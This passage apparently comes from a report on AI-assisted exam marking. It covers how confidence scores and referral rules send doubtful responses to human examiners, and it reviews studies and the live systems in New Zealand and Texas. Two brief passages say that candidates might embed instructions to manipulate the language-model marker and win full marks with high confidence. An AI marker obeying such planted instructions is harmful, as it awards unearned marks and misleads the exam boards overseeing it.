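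*Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica, 2025) reports a trial of this on 342 exams at ETH Zurich. GPT-5 marked scans of the students' handwriting, and the researchers compared its totals with those of teaching assistants. They used R², the share of the variation in the machine's totals that a straight-line fit to the human totals explains. With no referral, R² was 0.85. Accepting only decisions with a risk of 0.3 or less kept 81 per cent of them and raised R² to 0.89. A stricter rule, which also referred every decision to give no credit, raised it to 0.95 but left people to make about 70 per cent of the decisions.

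In one case, a strong student made a sign error and then reasoned correctly from the wrong result. The teaching assistant gave credit for the later step, but GPT-5 did not. The item-response model had predicted that this student would do well, so it flagged the decision.

The same error might not have been caught for a weaker student. Suppose a is 1.5 and b is 0. A candidate with an ability of 1.5 has a 90 per cent chance of earning the mark, and one with an ability of −1.5 has a 10 per cent chance. Both answer correctly, and the machine wrongly gives both nothing. The risk is 0.90 for the strong candidate and 0.10 for the weak one, so only the strong candidate's response goes to an examiner. This reintroduces something like the halo effect that boards try to avoid by splitting up scripts. A board should therefore not rely on this signal alone, and should check whether it corrects fewer of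 the errors that deprive weaker candidates of marks.

The method also needs enough questions to estimate ability well. The calculus exam had fewer than 20 marking criteria, and many students skipped some of the written questions because most of the marks were for multiple-choice ones.

### Comparing a response with similar ones

Some responses are hard to mark however good the software is. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, looked for them by examining how people had marked similar answers. They used 4,562 answers to science questions, which people had labelled correct or incorrect, and set aside 10 per cent for fitting the method. Software converted each answer in that 10 per cent into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped similar answers. The researchers calculated the entropy of the human labels in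 each group, which measures how mixed they are, on a scale from 0 to 1. A group with ten correct and ten incorrect answers scores 1, a group with 18 correct and two incorrect scores 0.47, and a group with only one label scores 0. Each new answer received the score of the nearest group.

This score does not directly measure disagreement between examiners, although the researchers describe it as a measure of ambiguity. "The current rises" and "the current falls" could end up in the same group with different labels, even though no examiner would hesitate over either. The score is still useful, because a machine that confuses such answers will make mistakes on them.

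Cong and colleagues combined this score with the length of the answer and three signals from a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. They fitted a statistical model to the human labels to set the weight of each input. The table compares the results after Platt scaling, and lower is better for every figure.

| Signal | Brier score | ECE | Maximum calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.259 |
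| Probability of each mark | 0.218 | 0.096 | 0.221 |
| Repeated runs | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.279 |
| Hybrid without similar responses | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.155 |
| Hybrid with similar responses | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.100 |

Repeated runs have the lowest ECE here, whereas Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found stated confidence best. Rescaling probably explains much of the difference, since they reported raw scores. Repeated runs also have the highest maximum error, so despite their low average error, their confidence is badly wrong over some range of scores.

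The hybrid was the best at choosing which answers to refer. The machine was right on 70.4 per cent of all test answers, and on about 90 per cent of those left after the researchers set aside the 40 per cent with the lowest confidence. About one in ten of the accepted marks was still wrong, which is too many for most exams.

These figures also imply that the machine was right on only about 41 per cent of the answers set aside. For a yes-or-no decision, that is worse than chance, so reversing those marks would have made them more accurate. The hybrid had therefore learned to correct some of the model's marking as well as to estimate its confidence. A board with several hundred human-marked answers should first find out whether it can use them to improve the marker, then measure how much referral adds.

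### One physics exam and three generations of system

*What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on how these signals change as models improve. It uses scripts from a handwritten thermodynamics exam that ETH Zurich held in January 2024. Of the 434 students who sat the exam, 252 agreed to take part, and their scripts came to 3,041 pages of equations, calculations and diagrams. Three successive systems marked the same scripts, and Kortemeyer compared the systems' totals with those of teaching assistants.

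| System | How it marked | Confidence signal | R² for all work | Share accepted | R² for accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Other software turned the pages into text, which GPT-4 marked ten times | Spread of the ten marks | 0.459 | 84.1% of scripts | 0.491 |
| 2025 | GPT-4o turned the pages into text, which GPT-4 Turbo marked ten times | Item-response pattern | 0.434 to 0.475 | 80%, 50% or 21% of decisions | 0.724, 0.908 or 0.959 |
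| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra read the scanned pages and marked them once | Written review flags | 0.937 | 62.8% of decisions | 0.980 |

In 2024, referring the scripts with the most variable marks hardly helped, partly because the software first described each diagram in words. If the description left out a line, all ten runs marked the same faulty text and could give the same wrong mark. On a question asking for a diagram of an aircraft engine's cycle, the system's marks had almost no relationship with the teaching assistants' (R² of 0.003). The 2025 system reached only 0.081 on that question. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that received the whole script and the full mark scheme together, reached 0.803.

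Using a better marker made more difference than using any of the confidence signals. GPT-6 Astra's marks on all the work followed the human totals more closely than the 2025 system's marks did on the half it accepted. Kortemeyer cannot say how much of the gain came from the model, because the prompts, the mark scheme and the way the system read the pages also changed.

R² does not show whether a marker is too generous or too harsh. A machine that gave everyone half the human mark would have an R² of 1. On the full scripts, marked out of 69.5, GPT-6 Astra gave about 1.7 to 1.9 points more than the teaching assistants at every level of performance. A board could subtract an average difference like this, but only after measuring it with benchmark marks.

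The 2026 system recommended human review where handwriting was illegible, a student gave conflicting final answers, a page seemed to be missing or the mark scheme was unclear. A concern about one criterion sent the whole part of the question to a person. This left 13,453 of 21,420 marking decisions with the machine. The machine's share was lowest, at 45.7 per cent, on the problem that included the engine diagram.

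The rise in R² from 0.937 to 0.980 probably overstates what the flags achieved. After referral, the machine might mark work worth 60 points for one student and 20 points for another. Both the machine and the teaching assistants will usually give the first student a higher subtotal, however well they mark, and this alone raises R². Errors can also cancel within a total. If the teaching assistants credit the first two of four steps and the machine credits the last two, both give two points while disagreeing on every step. The study does not report how many of the accepted decisions were wrong, which is the figure an exam board would most need.

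Unlike the other signals, the flags show the examiner what to look for. But the model applies its own unstated standard when flagging, and the flags have no numbers attached. A board therefore cannot rank the flagged responses by risk or make the system refer slightly more or fewer of them.

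## Deciding which responses go to an examiner

The board should decide what error rate it can tolerate and set the referral threshold to match. A round number such as 0.9 is a poor choice because the same confidence score can mean quite different error rates for different markers and questions.

### From a tolerable error rate to a threshold

1. Define an error (for essays, a mark outside the board's tolerance), and limit the share of accepted marks that may be wrong in this sense.
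2. Run the marker on benchmark responses it has never seen, and calculate the error rate among accepted marks at each possible threshold.
3. Choose the lowest threshold that meets the limit, because it gives examiners the least work.
4. Test that threshold, unchanged, on a fresh set of benchmark responses.

The table shows step 2 for the running example of 1,000 responses.

| Threshold | Accepted (coverage) | Errors among accepted marks | Error rate |
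|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 (40%) | 4 | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 700 (70%) | 28 | 4.0% |
| 0.90 | 900 (90%) | 68 | 7.6% |
| None | 1,000 (100%) | 120 | 12.0% |

A graph of error rate against coverage is called an error–coverage curve. With a limit of 5 per cent, the board would choose 0.95 and refer 300 responses. A limit of 2 per cent would double the referrals to 600.

Some curves never fall to the board's error limit. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues ran each model five times on yes-or-no decisions, the confidence score could only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so each curve had three points. With a 10 per cent error limit, the models could accept less than half a per cent of decisions on average. If no threshold meets the limit, the board needs a better marker or a better confidence signal.

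The board must also decide whether the error limit applies to accepted marks or to all final marks. The 28 errors are 4 per cent of the accepted marks but only 2.8 per cent of all 1,000 final marks, assuming examiners mark the other 300 perfectly. If examiners get 15 per cent of those wrong, the final error rate is 7.3 per cent. A limit on accepted marks is safer, because a machine that marks badly can still meet a limit on all final marks by referring most responses. If it accepted only 100 of the 1,000 responses and got 30 of them wrong, it would add only 3 percentage points to the final error rate.

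Some researchers choose the threshold without setting an error limit. Cong and colleagues describe a system by Zehner and colleagues that maximises Youden's index, which here would be the share of wrong marks referred plus the share of right marks accepted, minus one. In the running example, the index is 0.42 at a threshold of 0.99, 0.53 at 0.95 and 0.38 at 0.90, so this method would choose 0.95. It would choose the same threshold for a class quiz and a medical licensing exam, which makes it unsuitable for high-stakes exams.

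### Early work on short answers

In *Preventing Critical Scoring Errors in Short Answer Scoring with Confidence Estimation*, Funayama, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) set out to accept as many automated marks as possible without any "critical scoring errors", which they defined as errors of at least 20 per cent of the marks available. Two human markers differed by that much on about 6 per cent of responses.

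The researchers used six Japanese exam questions worth 12 to 16 marks each. For each question, they chose a confidence threshold that left no critical errors among 200 validation responses, then applied it to 200 new ones. Some new responses with critical errors were still accepted on four or five of the six questions, depending on the confidence signal. The worst case averaged 2.6 critical errors among about 55 accepted responses. When the signal was the model's own probability, the thresholds ranged from 0.86 to almost 1, so a single threshold for the whole paper would have suited some questions badly.

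The machine made critical errors even where its QWK was high. On two questions with QWKs of 0.95 and 0.93 over all responses, 1.5 to 2 per cent of its marks were critically wrong.

In a later version, described in *Balancing Cost and Quality* (Funayama, Sato and colleagues, 2022), the exam's administrators set the tolerable error. Software then found the threshold that accepted the most responses within that limit on one set of data, and the researchers tested it on another. The error stayed close to the limit in most settings. Under the strictest limit, however, the machine could accept only about half as many responses on questions where human markers agreed less. The researchers suggest that errors in the human marks made some correct machine marks look wrong, which raised the threshold. They applied the limit to the final marks and assumed that human markers make no errors, so it has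 the weakness described above.

### Two systems from Stockholm

*CHiLLER*, a conference paper by Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2027), reports a test at Stockholm University in which a small open model marked 180 answers from a master's exam in data mining. The model made 12 large errors, counting as large any difference of two or more marks from the teacher. The researchers fixed the threshold at 0.50 before the test and also reported the results that other thresholds would have given.

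| Threshold | Referred | Large errors caught | Accepted | Large errors left | Exact agreement on accepted marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 180 | 12 (6.7%) | 74.4% |
| 0.45 | 19 | 8 | 161 | 4 (2.5%) | 78.9% |
| 0.50 | 29 | 9 | 151 | 3 (2.0%) | 82.1% |
| 0.60 | 53 | 11 | 127 | 1 (0.8%) | 86.6% |

The confidence scores helped examiners find large errors. At a threshold of 0.50, examiners read 29 answers and catch nine large errors, or about one for every three answers, while 29 answers chosen at random would have contained about two. The returns diminish quickly above that threshold. Raising it to 0.60 gives examiners 24 more answers to read and catches two more large errors, or one for every 12 answers.

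At the same rates, an exam with 100,000 responses would have about 16,100 referrals at 0.50 and 1,670 large errors among the accepted marks. At 0.60, it would have about 29,400 referrals and 560 large errors. Smaller errors would be far more common. At 0.50, 27 of the 151 accepted marks, or 18 per cent, differed from the teacher's by at least one mark.

The system saved little marking on this exam. Teachers had marked 796 of the 976 answers to train and calibrate it, so with the 29 referrals, people would have marked about 85 per cent of the answers. The preparation required about 18 marked answers per question, which would be a much smaller share of the marking with thousands of candidates.

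The same group's earlier system, *CHiL(L)Grader*, reportedly marked 35 to 65 per cent of responses automatically at a QWK of at least 0.80. On data-mining answers, it accepted 35.1 per cent with a QWK of 0.882. On one set of engineering answers, it accepted 44.6 per cent with a QWK of 0.840 at a threshold of 0.8, but 90.3 per cent with a QWK of 0.672 at a threshold of 0.5. On school science questions the model had not seen, QWK peaked at 0.764. None of these results comes near 65 per cent coverage at a QWK of 0.80. The 35 to 65 per cent range also partly reflects the researchers' choice of thresholds, which typically kept coverage within it.

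QWK is also a weak measure for setting an error limit. Of the 46 data-mining answers that make up the 35.1 per cent, the machine was more than one mark out on five. A board that wants to avoid large errors should limit them directly.

### How little a small test can prove

Three large errors in 151 accepted answers is a rate of 2 per cent, but the true rate could be much higher or lower. The upper end of the usual 95 per cent interval is the rate p at which three or fewer errors would turn up only 2.5 per cent of the time:

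Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(151, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(151 − k) = 0.025.

Here C(151, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from 151. The solution is about 5.7 per cent, and the matching calculation for the lower end gives about 0.4 per cent. The 83,900 accepted marks in the larger exam could therefore contain from about 350 to 4,800 large errors. This range is probably still too narrow for another exam, because all 180 answers came from one course.

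A threshold can also look good by luck, especially if the board has tried many on the same data. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that classical methods of trading error against coverage do not generally guarantee the error rate among accepted answers. One remedy it describes is to apply the limit to an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. In the running example, 28 errors in 700 accepted marks meet a limit of 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent upper bound is about 5.5 per cent, which exceeds it. A cautious board would raise the threshold or mark more benchmark responses. With four times as many responses and the same error rate, the bound would fall to about 4.7 per cent.

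Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, offer a method whose guarantee holds even for small samples. It can limit the size of errors as well as their number. They tested it on drug discovery, health predictions and language models rather than exams. The guarantee requires "exchangeable" data, meaning that live responses must be statistically interchangeable with the benchmark ones. A benchmark built from last year's questions would usually break that condition, and one drawn only from the schools whose scripts arrived first might too.

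*Beyond the Score* (2025) uses a related method that gives each essay a set of plausible marks. In a simple version, software calculates one minus the probability the model gave to each benchmark essay's correct mark. It then sets a cut-off so that about 90 per cent of these values are at or below it. For a new essay, the set contains every mark whose value, calculated the same way, is at or below the cut-off. This set will include the correct mark at least 90 per cent of the time. A board could accept essays whose set contains only one mark and refer the rest.

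However, the 90 per cent applies to all essays together. If 300 of 1,000 essays have a single-mark set, all 100 of the expected misses could fall among those 300, and a third of the accepted marks would then be wrong. The board therefore still has to measure the error rate among the marks it accepts.

### Grade boundaries and whole scripts

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score does not distinguish a one-mark error in the middle of a grade from one that turns a pass into a fail. A better score for deciding referrals is the probability that the candidate's total falls in the right grade. Suppose a machine gives a total of 24 and puts probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on totals from 22 to 26. Its confidence in 24 is 0.4 wherever the grade boundaries are. If the nearest boundary is 20, the grade is certain to be right. If the boundary is 24, the probability that the grade is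 right is 0.7.

In *Enhancing Marker Scoring Accuracy through Ordinal Confidence Modelling in Educational Assessments*, Chakravarty, Brenchley and colleagues (2025) built this calculation into a system for an English exam at Cambridge University Press & Assessment. The exam places candidates in one of three levels based on their total mark out of 40 for two pieces of writing. On its own, the machine placed 91.6 per cent of 322 candidates in the same level as the combined marks of 15 examiners did. With the best version of the confidence model, the system could release 47 per cent of results with no wrong levels.

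Luck probably played a part in that result. It covers only about 150 candidates, and a true error rate of 1 per cent would produce no errors among that many about one time in five. It was also the best result from six versions, and the other five could release only 20 to 41 per cent on the same terms. The version that produced it had an AUROC of 0.56, the lowest of the six and barely better than guessing.

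Errors on single responses also add up over a script. If each of 20 one-mark responses has an independent 95 per cent chance of being marked correctly, the chance that all 20 are marked correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports errors in total marks for a 35-mark computer vision exam with 570 students. The best of 171 machine configurations had an average error of 1.64 marks, while two human graders differed by 2.61 marks on average.

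If the machine's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an average error of 1.64 means a standard deviation of about 2.1 marks. A candidate two marks above the pass mark would then have roughly a one in six chance of deserving a total below it. For a candidate four marks above, the chance is about 3 per cent. A board might therefore refer every candidate within four marks of the pass mark.

A four-mark margin suits an exam with a single pass mark. If grade boundaries were only six marks apart, every candidate between two boundaries would be within four marks of one, and examiners would have to mark nearly everything. The board could instead refer only the responses that add most to the uncertainty in a candidate's total. Suppose a candidate is two marks above a boundary, and the error in the total has a standard deviation of 1.8. If five of the 20 responses account for three-quarters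 of the variance, the standard deviation falls to 0.9 once an examiner marks those five. If the total stays the same and the examiner is right, the chance that the candidate belongs below the boundary falls from 13 per cent to about 1 per cent.

GCSE and A level boards set their grade boundaries late, so they could first refer responses using a provisional range based on earlier years, then make a second round of referrals once the boundaries are final. They should refer candidates on both sides of a boundary, because re-marking only those just below it would correct wrong fails but not wrong passes.

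### Responses that always need a person

Some responses should go to a person even if the machine is certain of the mark.

- **Blank responses.** The machine may be right that an empty image earns zero, but the answer could be on an extra page or missing because of a scanning fault.
- **Off-topic responses.** The candidate may have answered a different question under the wrong number.
- **Illegible responses.** The software may have guessed the words and then marked its guess with high confidence.
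- **Responses that raise a safety concern.** If a candidate writes about abuse or self-harm, someone trained to respond should see it at once. This alert should bypass the marking queue.

Responses that try to manipulate the automated marker should also go to an examiner, since they can earn full marks with maximum confidence. The Texas Education Agency already refers responses for low confidence and for "condition codes", which flag unusual responses such as those outside the engine's vocabulary. New Zealand also considers closeness to the pass mark.

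### Building a combined rule

Suppose 5,000 candidates each answer 20 questions, giving 100,000 responses. The board always refers 2 per cent of them for the reasons above. It also refers the 16 per cent with low confidence, and all responses from the 10 per cent of candidates closest to the pass mark. Examiners then check a random sample of 1,500 of the remaining accepted marks. The table is based on the assumption that the rules select responses independently of each other.

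| Rule, in order | Responses that meet it | New readings | Responses not yet read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refer | 2,000 | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Low confidence | 16,000 | 15,680 | 82,320 |
| Candidate near the pass mark | 10,000 | 8,232 | 74,088 |
| Random check | 1,500 | 1,500 | 72,588 |

Examiners would read 27,412 responses, or about 27 per cent, compared with 16 per cent under the confidence rule alone. At two minutes each, these would take about 914 hours to mark, whereas marking every response would take 3,333 hours. If the board referred only five more responses from each candidate near the pass mark, examiners would read 21,680 responses. Real overlaps will differ, so a board should count them in a trial before it hires examiners.

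The near-pass rule has to run after examiners have marked the earlier referrals, because their marks may move candidates towards or away from the pass mark.

### Checking accepted marks at random

During live marking, a random check of accepted marks is the only dependable way to find out how often the machine gives a wrong mark with high confidence. The board should draw the sample from all accepted marks, including those with the highest confidence. Examiners should mark these responses without seeing the machine's mark or knowing that they are part of a check.

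Finding no errors does not mean that there are none. If examiners check n marks and find no large error, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate p comes from

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or approximately p = 3/n.

With 500 checks, the limit is 0.6 per cent, which would still allow about 440 large errors among the 74,088 accepted marks in the example. With 1,500 checks, it is 0.2 per cent, or about 150 errors. Finding one large error in 500 checks would raise the limit from 0.6 to about 0.9 per cent.

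The overall limit may not hold within small groups, so they need extra checks here, as they do in the benchmark. If only ten of the checked responses came from one group and the machine marked all ten correctly, it could still be making large errors on up to 26 per cent of that group's accepted responses.

The examiners who check the machine's marks will make mistakes too. In the 2020 study by Funayama and colleagues, two examiners differed by a large amount on 6 per cent of responses. At that rate, 500 checks could produce about 30 large gaps even if the machine marked as well as an examiner. A senior examiner has to settle these gaps before the board counts them as machine errors.

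Checking should begin on the first day of marking. The board should decide beforehand what result would make it stop accepting the machine's marks on a question and send examiners the responses already accepted.

### When referrals exceed capacity

A board can easily underestimate how many responses will be referred. The Stockholm system referred 29 of 180 answers, which is consistent with a true rate of about 11 to 22 per cent. For 100,000 responses, the confidence rule alone would then refer about 11,000 to 22,000. The board should have enough examiners available for the higher figure.

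If the queue still grows too long, the board could lower the threshold, but more large errors would go uncorrected. In the Stockholm test, moving it from 0.50 to 0.45 would have saved about 5,600 readings per 100,000 responses and left about 560 more large errors. The board would be abandoning the error limit it had tested, and candidates whose responses were processed after the change would have less protection than earlier candidates. A surge in referrals may also mean that this year's responses differ from the benchmark ones, in which case the confidence scores may be less reliable than they were in testing.

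Referring a fixed share of each batch, such as the 10 per cent with the lowest confidence, keeps the workload steady but lets the error rate vary. If one batch contains twice as many doubtful responses as another, examiners still read the same share, so more marking errors go uncorrected.

It is safer to bring in reserve examiners or extend the marking period. The board can also put candidates near a grade boundary first in the queue, as long as examiners eventually mark every referred response. If some are still unmarked on results day, the board should delay those candidates' results instead of using the machine's marks.

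## Referral in live public exams: New Zealand and Texas

New Zealand and Texas use automated marking with referral to human examiners in public exams, and in each, people read roughly three in ten pieces of work. New Zealand mostly refers candidates near the pass mark, while Texas mostly refers responses with low confidence scores and also has people mark a random tenth.

### Which software marked New Zealand's exams

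The New Zealand writing test in the earlier examples, Literacy Writing, is a pass-or-fail test that counts towards the literacy requirement for the country's main school qualification. NZQA runs it twice a year, in two-week sessions with different questions each week. Students write one piece of about 150 words and another of 250 to 300 words. Each piece is marked out of 16, so a script is marked out of 32.

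NZQA has used two automated markers, and its published figures are easy to misread without knowing which one they describe.

| Session | Source of the live marks | Role of NZQA's own model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 pilot | Examiners, it appears, since NZQA dates live machine marking from 2025 | Built that year and later compared with examiners on pilot responses |
| May 2025 | A commercial model, with examiners | Compared with examiners afterwards |
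| September 2025 | The commercial model, with examiners | Trial and quality checks |
| May 2026 | NZQA's own model, with examiners | First live use |

The dates come from NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* and from two reviews it commissioned from the New Zealand Council for Educational Research. The first review, *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026), confirms that the commercial model gave the live marks in both 2025 sessions. NZQA's own model joined the process in September 2025 and replaced the commercial one in May 2026.

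NZQA says the pilot covered about 36,000 responses. Dong and colleagues analysed pilot data containing 69,978 essays, so NZQA's figure probably counts scripts, each with two essays. NZQA reports that in May 2025, 43 examiners blind-marked the work of 20,128 students (over 36 per cent of the entry) whose marks were close to the pass boundary.

The 64.9 per cent exact agreement that NZQA reported for that session presumably refers to the commercial model. Dong and colleagues found 79.7 per cent for NZQA's own model on human-marked responses from the same session, though they merged marks of 0 and 1, which makes agreement slightly easier. The 64.9 per cent and the 2026 results therefore probably come from different products, so the difference between them would not measure one product's improvement.

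Speed was the main reason for the change. NZQA returned results between 3.5 and 4.5 weeks sooner in 2025 than in 2024, which it credits to machine marking and other improvements.

### The 2026 referral rule

In May 2026 NZQA chose three groups of scripts for blind marking by its top examiners.

| Group | Scripts | Approximate share of all scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence or a safety concern | About 5,500 | 10% |
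| Very low or very high machine marks | Up to 1,000 | 2% |
| Near the expected pass mark | About 10,000 | 18% |
| Total | About 16,500 | 30% |

These figures imply that about 55,000 students entered, so about 38,500 received a result without an examiner reading their work. They also fit the data Dong and Darr analysed in the second review, which contain 16,460 non-blank answers to the first question and 15,946 to the second.

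About 60 per cent of the examiners' work is on responses referred because they are close to the pass mark, which is sensible in an exam with only one boundary. Responses with extreme marks are referred because marks of 1 and 4 are rare, and NZQA needs accurate examples of them to check and retrain the model.

The low-confidence flag comes from a large language model that checks responses for problems, including off-topic writing. Dong and Darr doubt whether the model catches students who copy out the question or the mark scheme, and warn that a student might write instructions to manipulate it. In September 2025, 1,360 responses in the low-confidence group, about a quarter of the total, were blank, and simple software could have found them.

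Neither the second review nor NZQA's public page explains what happens when the examiner and the machine disagree. NZQA describes the human marking as a way to "check and verify results", which suggests that examiners can change them. It is unclear whether the examiner's mark always replaces the machine's, which matters to students near the pass mark.

### Results from May 2026

Dong and Darr compared the machine's marks with the examiners' on 32,406 responses. The earlier worked example of QWK used some of these responses. The table also gives their results for the September 2025 trial of the same system, before NZQA retrained it.

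| Measure | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement on each criterion | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Exact agreement on the total out of 16 | 36.2% | 40.1% |
| Total within one mark | 76.4% | 84.5% |
| QWK for totals | 0.857 | 0.872 |
| Machine's average total minus examiners' | −0.51 | −0.29 |

Retraining may have helped, but the questions, students and rules for choosing scripts also changed, so the two columns cannot show how much of the gain came from retraining. The September sample had no group with extreme marks, and NZQA selected it using the commercial model's marks.

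On average, the machine gave lower marks than the examiners on all four questions. In week 1 its marks averaged 0.28 lower than the examiners' on the first question and 0.43 lower on the second, a total of about 0.7 marks out of 32 for the whole script. The difference exceeded the customary limit of 0.15 standard deviations for six of the 16 combinations of question and criterion, including language on all four questions. These figures use the machine's marks before rounding.

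Accuracy, which covers grammar, spelling and punctuation, was the weakest criterion. On the second question in week 1, examiners gave 2,693 responses a 3 for accuracy, and the machine gave 1,509 of them a 2. The machine seems to apply a higher standard for a 3 than examiners do. Dong and Darr recommend that NZQA concentrate on the distinction between a 2 and a 3 when it next retrains the model.

Rounding explains part of the machine's failure to distinguish between the other three criteria. Its marks for them correlated at 0.79 to 0.90 before rounding and at 0.90 to 0.93 after. Even the unrounded correlations were well above the examiners' 0.61 to 0.63, which suggests that the machine was largely marking overall quality three times. This might do little harm to a pass-or-fail result, but a teacher could not rely on the separate marks to decide whether a student needs help with ideas or with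 organisation. Dong and Darr suggest training the model on more essays that are strong on one criterion and weak on another.

Very large errors were rare. The machine and the examiner differed by two or more marks on about 254 of 129,624 criterion marks, and by three or four marks on 19. The reviewers advise NZQA to investigate these cases, especially any that the machine did not flag as low confidence.

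### Differences between groups

The results by school show a gap similar to the one for Pacific students described earlier. New Zealand's Equity Index estimates how far social and economic barriers affect a school's students. Examiners gave higher marks to students at schools with fewer barriers, and the machine widened that difference on all four questions, by 0.018 to 0.055 marks per criterion. In week 2, the increase came to about 0.4 marks over a whole script.

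This effect is small, and below the largest in September 2025, when the machine widened the same gap by 0.13 marks per criterion on one question. A difference of 0.4 marks can still decide the result for someone on the boundary if no examiner corrects it.

In the review by Dong and Darr, the table of agreement by group almost certainly gives September 2025 figures for the three Equity Index groups under the heading of the live session in May 2026. The numbers of responses in those rows are identical to those in the September data, and the exact agreement of 70 to 74 per cent is well below the 79 to 81 per cent for every other group. The review therefore contains no agreement rates by Equity Index for the live session.

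### Why hard cases cannot give an overall error rate

The agreement figures cover only the scripts that NZQA chose for examiners to read, about 30 per cent of the total. On those scripts, the machine matched 79.6 per cent of the examiners' criterion marks. Agreement across all scripts would be about 94 per cent if the machine would have matched an examiner on every mark in the other 70 per cent, and 24 per cent if it would have matched none. The true figure is surely much closer to the top of that range, but it cannot be calculated from this sample alone.

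The 79.6 per cent figure may not be a minimum, because the scripts examiners read were not necessarily the hardest to mark. Most were selected for their distance from the pass mark, which has little to do with how hard a script is to mark. The unread scripts probably include many strong ones, and the machine is poor at recognising the best work. On the first question in week 1, it gave a 3 for content to 359 of the 597 responses that examiners marked 4.

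Weighting the results to match the real mix of responses cannot solve this problem, because weighting works only if every kind of response had some chance of being selected. Most scripts well away from the pass mark had no chance unless the machine flagged them.

Dong and Darr therefore advise NZQA to add a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts, and to consider having two examiners mark each one. If the machine agreed with examiners 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no outcome, a sample of 500 scripts would measure that rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, and 1,000 to within about 2.5. Double marking would show how often examiners agree with each other on this exam. At present, the comparison relies on outside evidence. The first review compared the machine's QWK of 0.717 with a typical figure of about 0.6 for two people, taken from published research and a different writing test.

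The reviewers also suggest widening the high-mark group from totals of 30–32 to 28–32. More contentiously, they propose shrinking the group near the pass mark or ending blind marking there. They base this on high agreement for those scripts, but give no separate figures for them. They also give no separate figures for the low-confidence scripts, so readers cannot tell whether the confidence flag finds more errors than random selection would.

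### How Texas trains its engine and refers responses

Texas publishes this kind of evidence for its school tests, called STAAR. Every STAAR reading test, from third grade (about age eight) to the second year of high school English, includes two short written answers and an essay. The state has used what it calls hybrid scoring since December 2023. The fullest account is the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, which covers 9,690,388 responses to 24 questions.

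The engine is a set of statistical models for each question, which use measures of writing quality and meaning. It first learns from responses that people marked when the state tried out the question. During the live test, people mark a random 10 per cent of responses. The supplier, Cambium Assessment, retrains the engine on the first of these marks to arrive, to take account of how students wrote in the live test, and then has it mark everything again.

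Another model estimates confidence by predicting whether the engine's mark will match the final human mark. It is trained on responses outside the engine's training set. The tenth of responses with the lowest confidence go to human markers. The total referred is more than a tenth because the original and retrained engines each flag about a tenth, and their lists overlap only partly.

| Reason for human marking, spring 2024 | Responses | Share |
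|---|---|---|
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual response | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| All human-marked | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

When a human examiner marks a response, that mark is always final, and the examiner does not see the engine's mark. The share of responses marked by humans ranged from 23.6 per cent on one essay to 37.5 per cent on another. The agency had promised at least 25 per cent for each course, but the published counts for second-year high school English come to 24.7 per cent.

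The confidence scores do find responses that the engine marks badly.

| Measure | Random sample | Low-confidence sample |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers: exact agreement between two people | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Short answers: exact agreement between engine and people | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Essay ideas, out of 6: exact agreement between engine and people | 49–59% | 33–50% |
| Essay ideas: QWK between engine and people | 0.86–0.92 | 0.51–0.76 |

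Low-confidence answers are harder for people to mark too, but the engine's agreement falls much further. The narrower spread of marks in that sample explains part of the drop in QWK, but it less easily explains the fall in exact agreement.

The random sample includes responses at every confidence level, so its agreement rate is not the rate for accepted marks alone. The Texas Education Agency does not publish that figure, but a rough calculation from its averages gives about 90 per cent for short answers. The cut-off is also set by a fixed share of responses rather than by a limit on errors.

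Both test samples also have weaknesses, although they gave similar results for short answers, 87.1 and 87.8 per cent. Cambium used part of the random sample to retrain the engine, so the engine had already seen some of the responses it was tested on. The smaller sample, which Cambium kept back for testing, came from data made up mostly of responses on which two people had agreed, and such responses are probably easier to mark.

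### The dispute over zeros

Districts began to complain soon after the state introduced the engine. Stephanie Elizalde, who runs the Dallas school district, told NBC DFW that 45 to 50 per cent of students were scoring zero, depending on grade level. WFAA reported that the share of Dallas fifth-graders scoring zero rose from 25 to 49 per cent in a year. Elizalde suspected the engine because it was new.

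The state's data from spring 2024 give little support to that suspicion. On the fifth-grade essay, people gave zero for ideas to 47 per cent of a random sample of 34,128 responses from across Texas, while the engine gave zero to 38 per cent of the same responses. A zero for ideas means zero for the whole essay, so human marking would also have produced very high numbers of zeros. The engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than people did on all eight essays.

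The agency blamed the mark scheme, which allows a zero for a genuine attempt. That explains why zeros are common, but the scheme was already in use in spring 2023, so it cannot by itself explain why they jumped the following year. A harder essay question might explain the increase.

One part of the complaint remains untested. The engine flags unusual responses with nine condition codes, six of which bring an automatic zero that no person checks. These six cover blank responses, refusals such as "I don't know", writing mainly in Spanish, repeated text, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays that mostly copy the passage or question. In spring 2024, they gave zeros to about 10 per cent of essays, or some 320,000, and to almost 16 per cent of those in third grade.

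Most of those zeros are probably right. Human markers gave zero to at least 97 per cent of responses with another code, which marks words missing from the engine's training data. But the random check excluded the six automatic codes, so the study has no equivalent evidence for them. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) had also given the impression that all coded responses would go to trained human markers.

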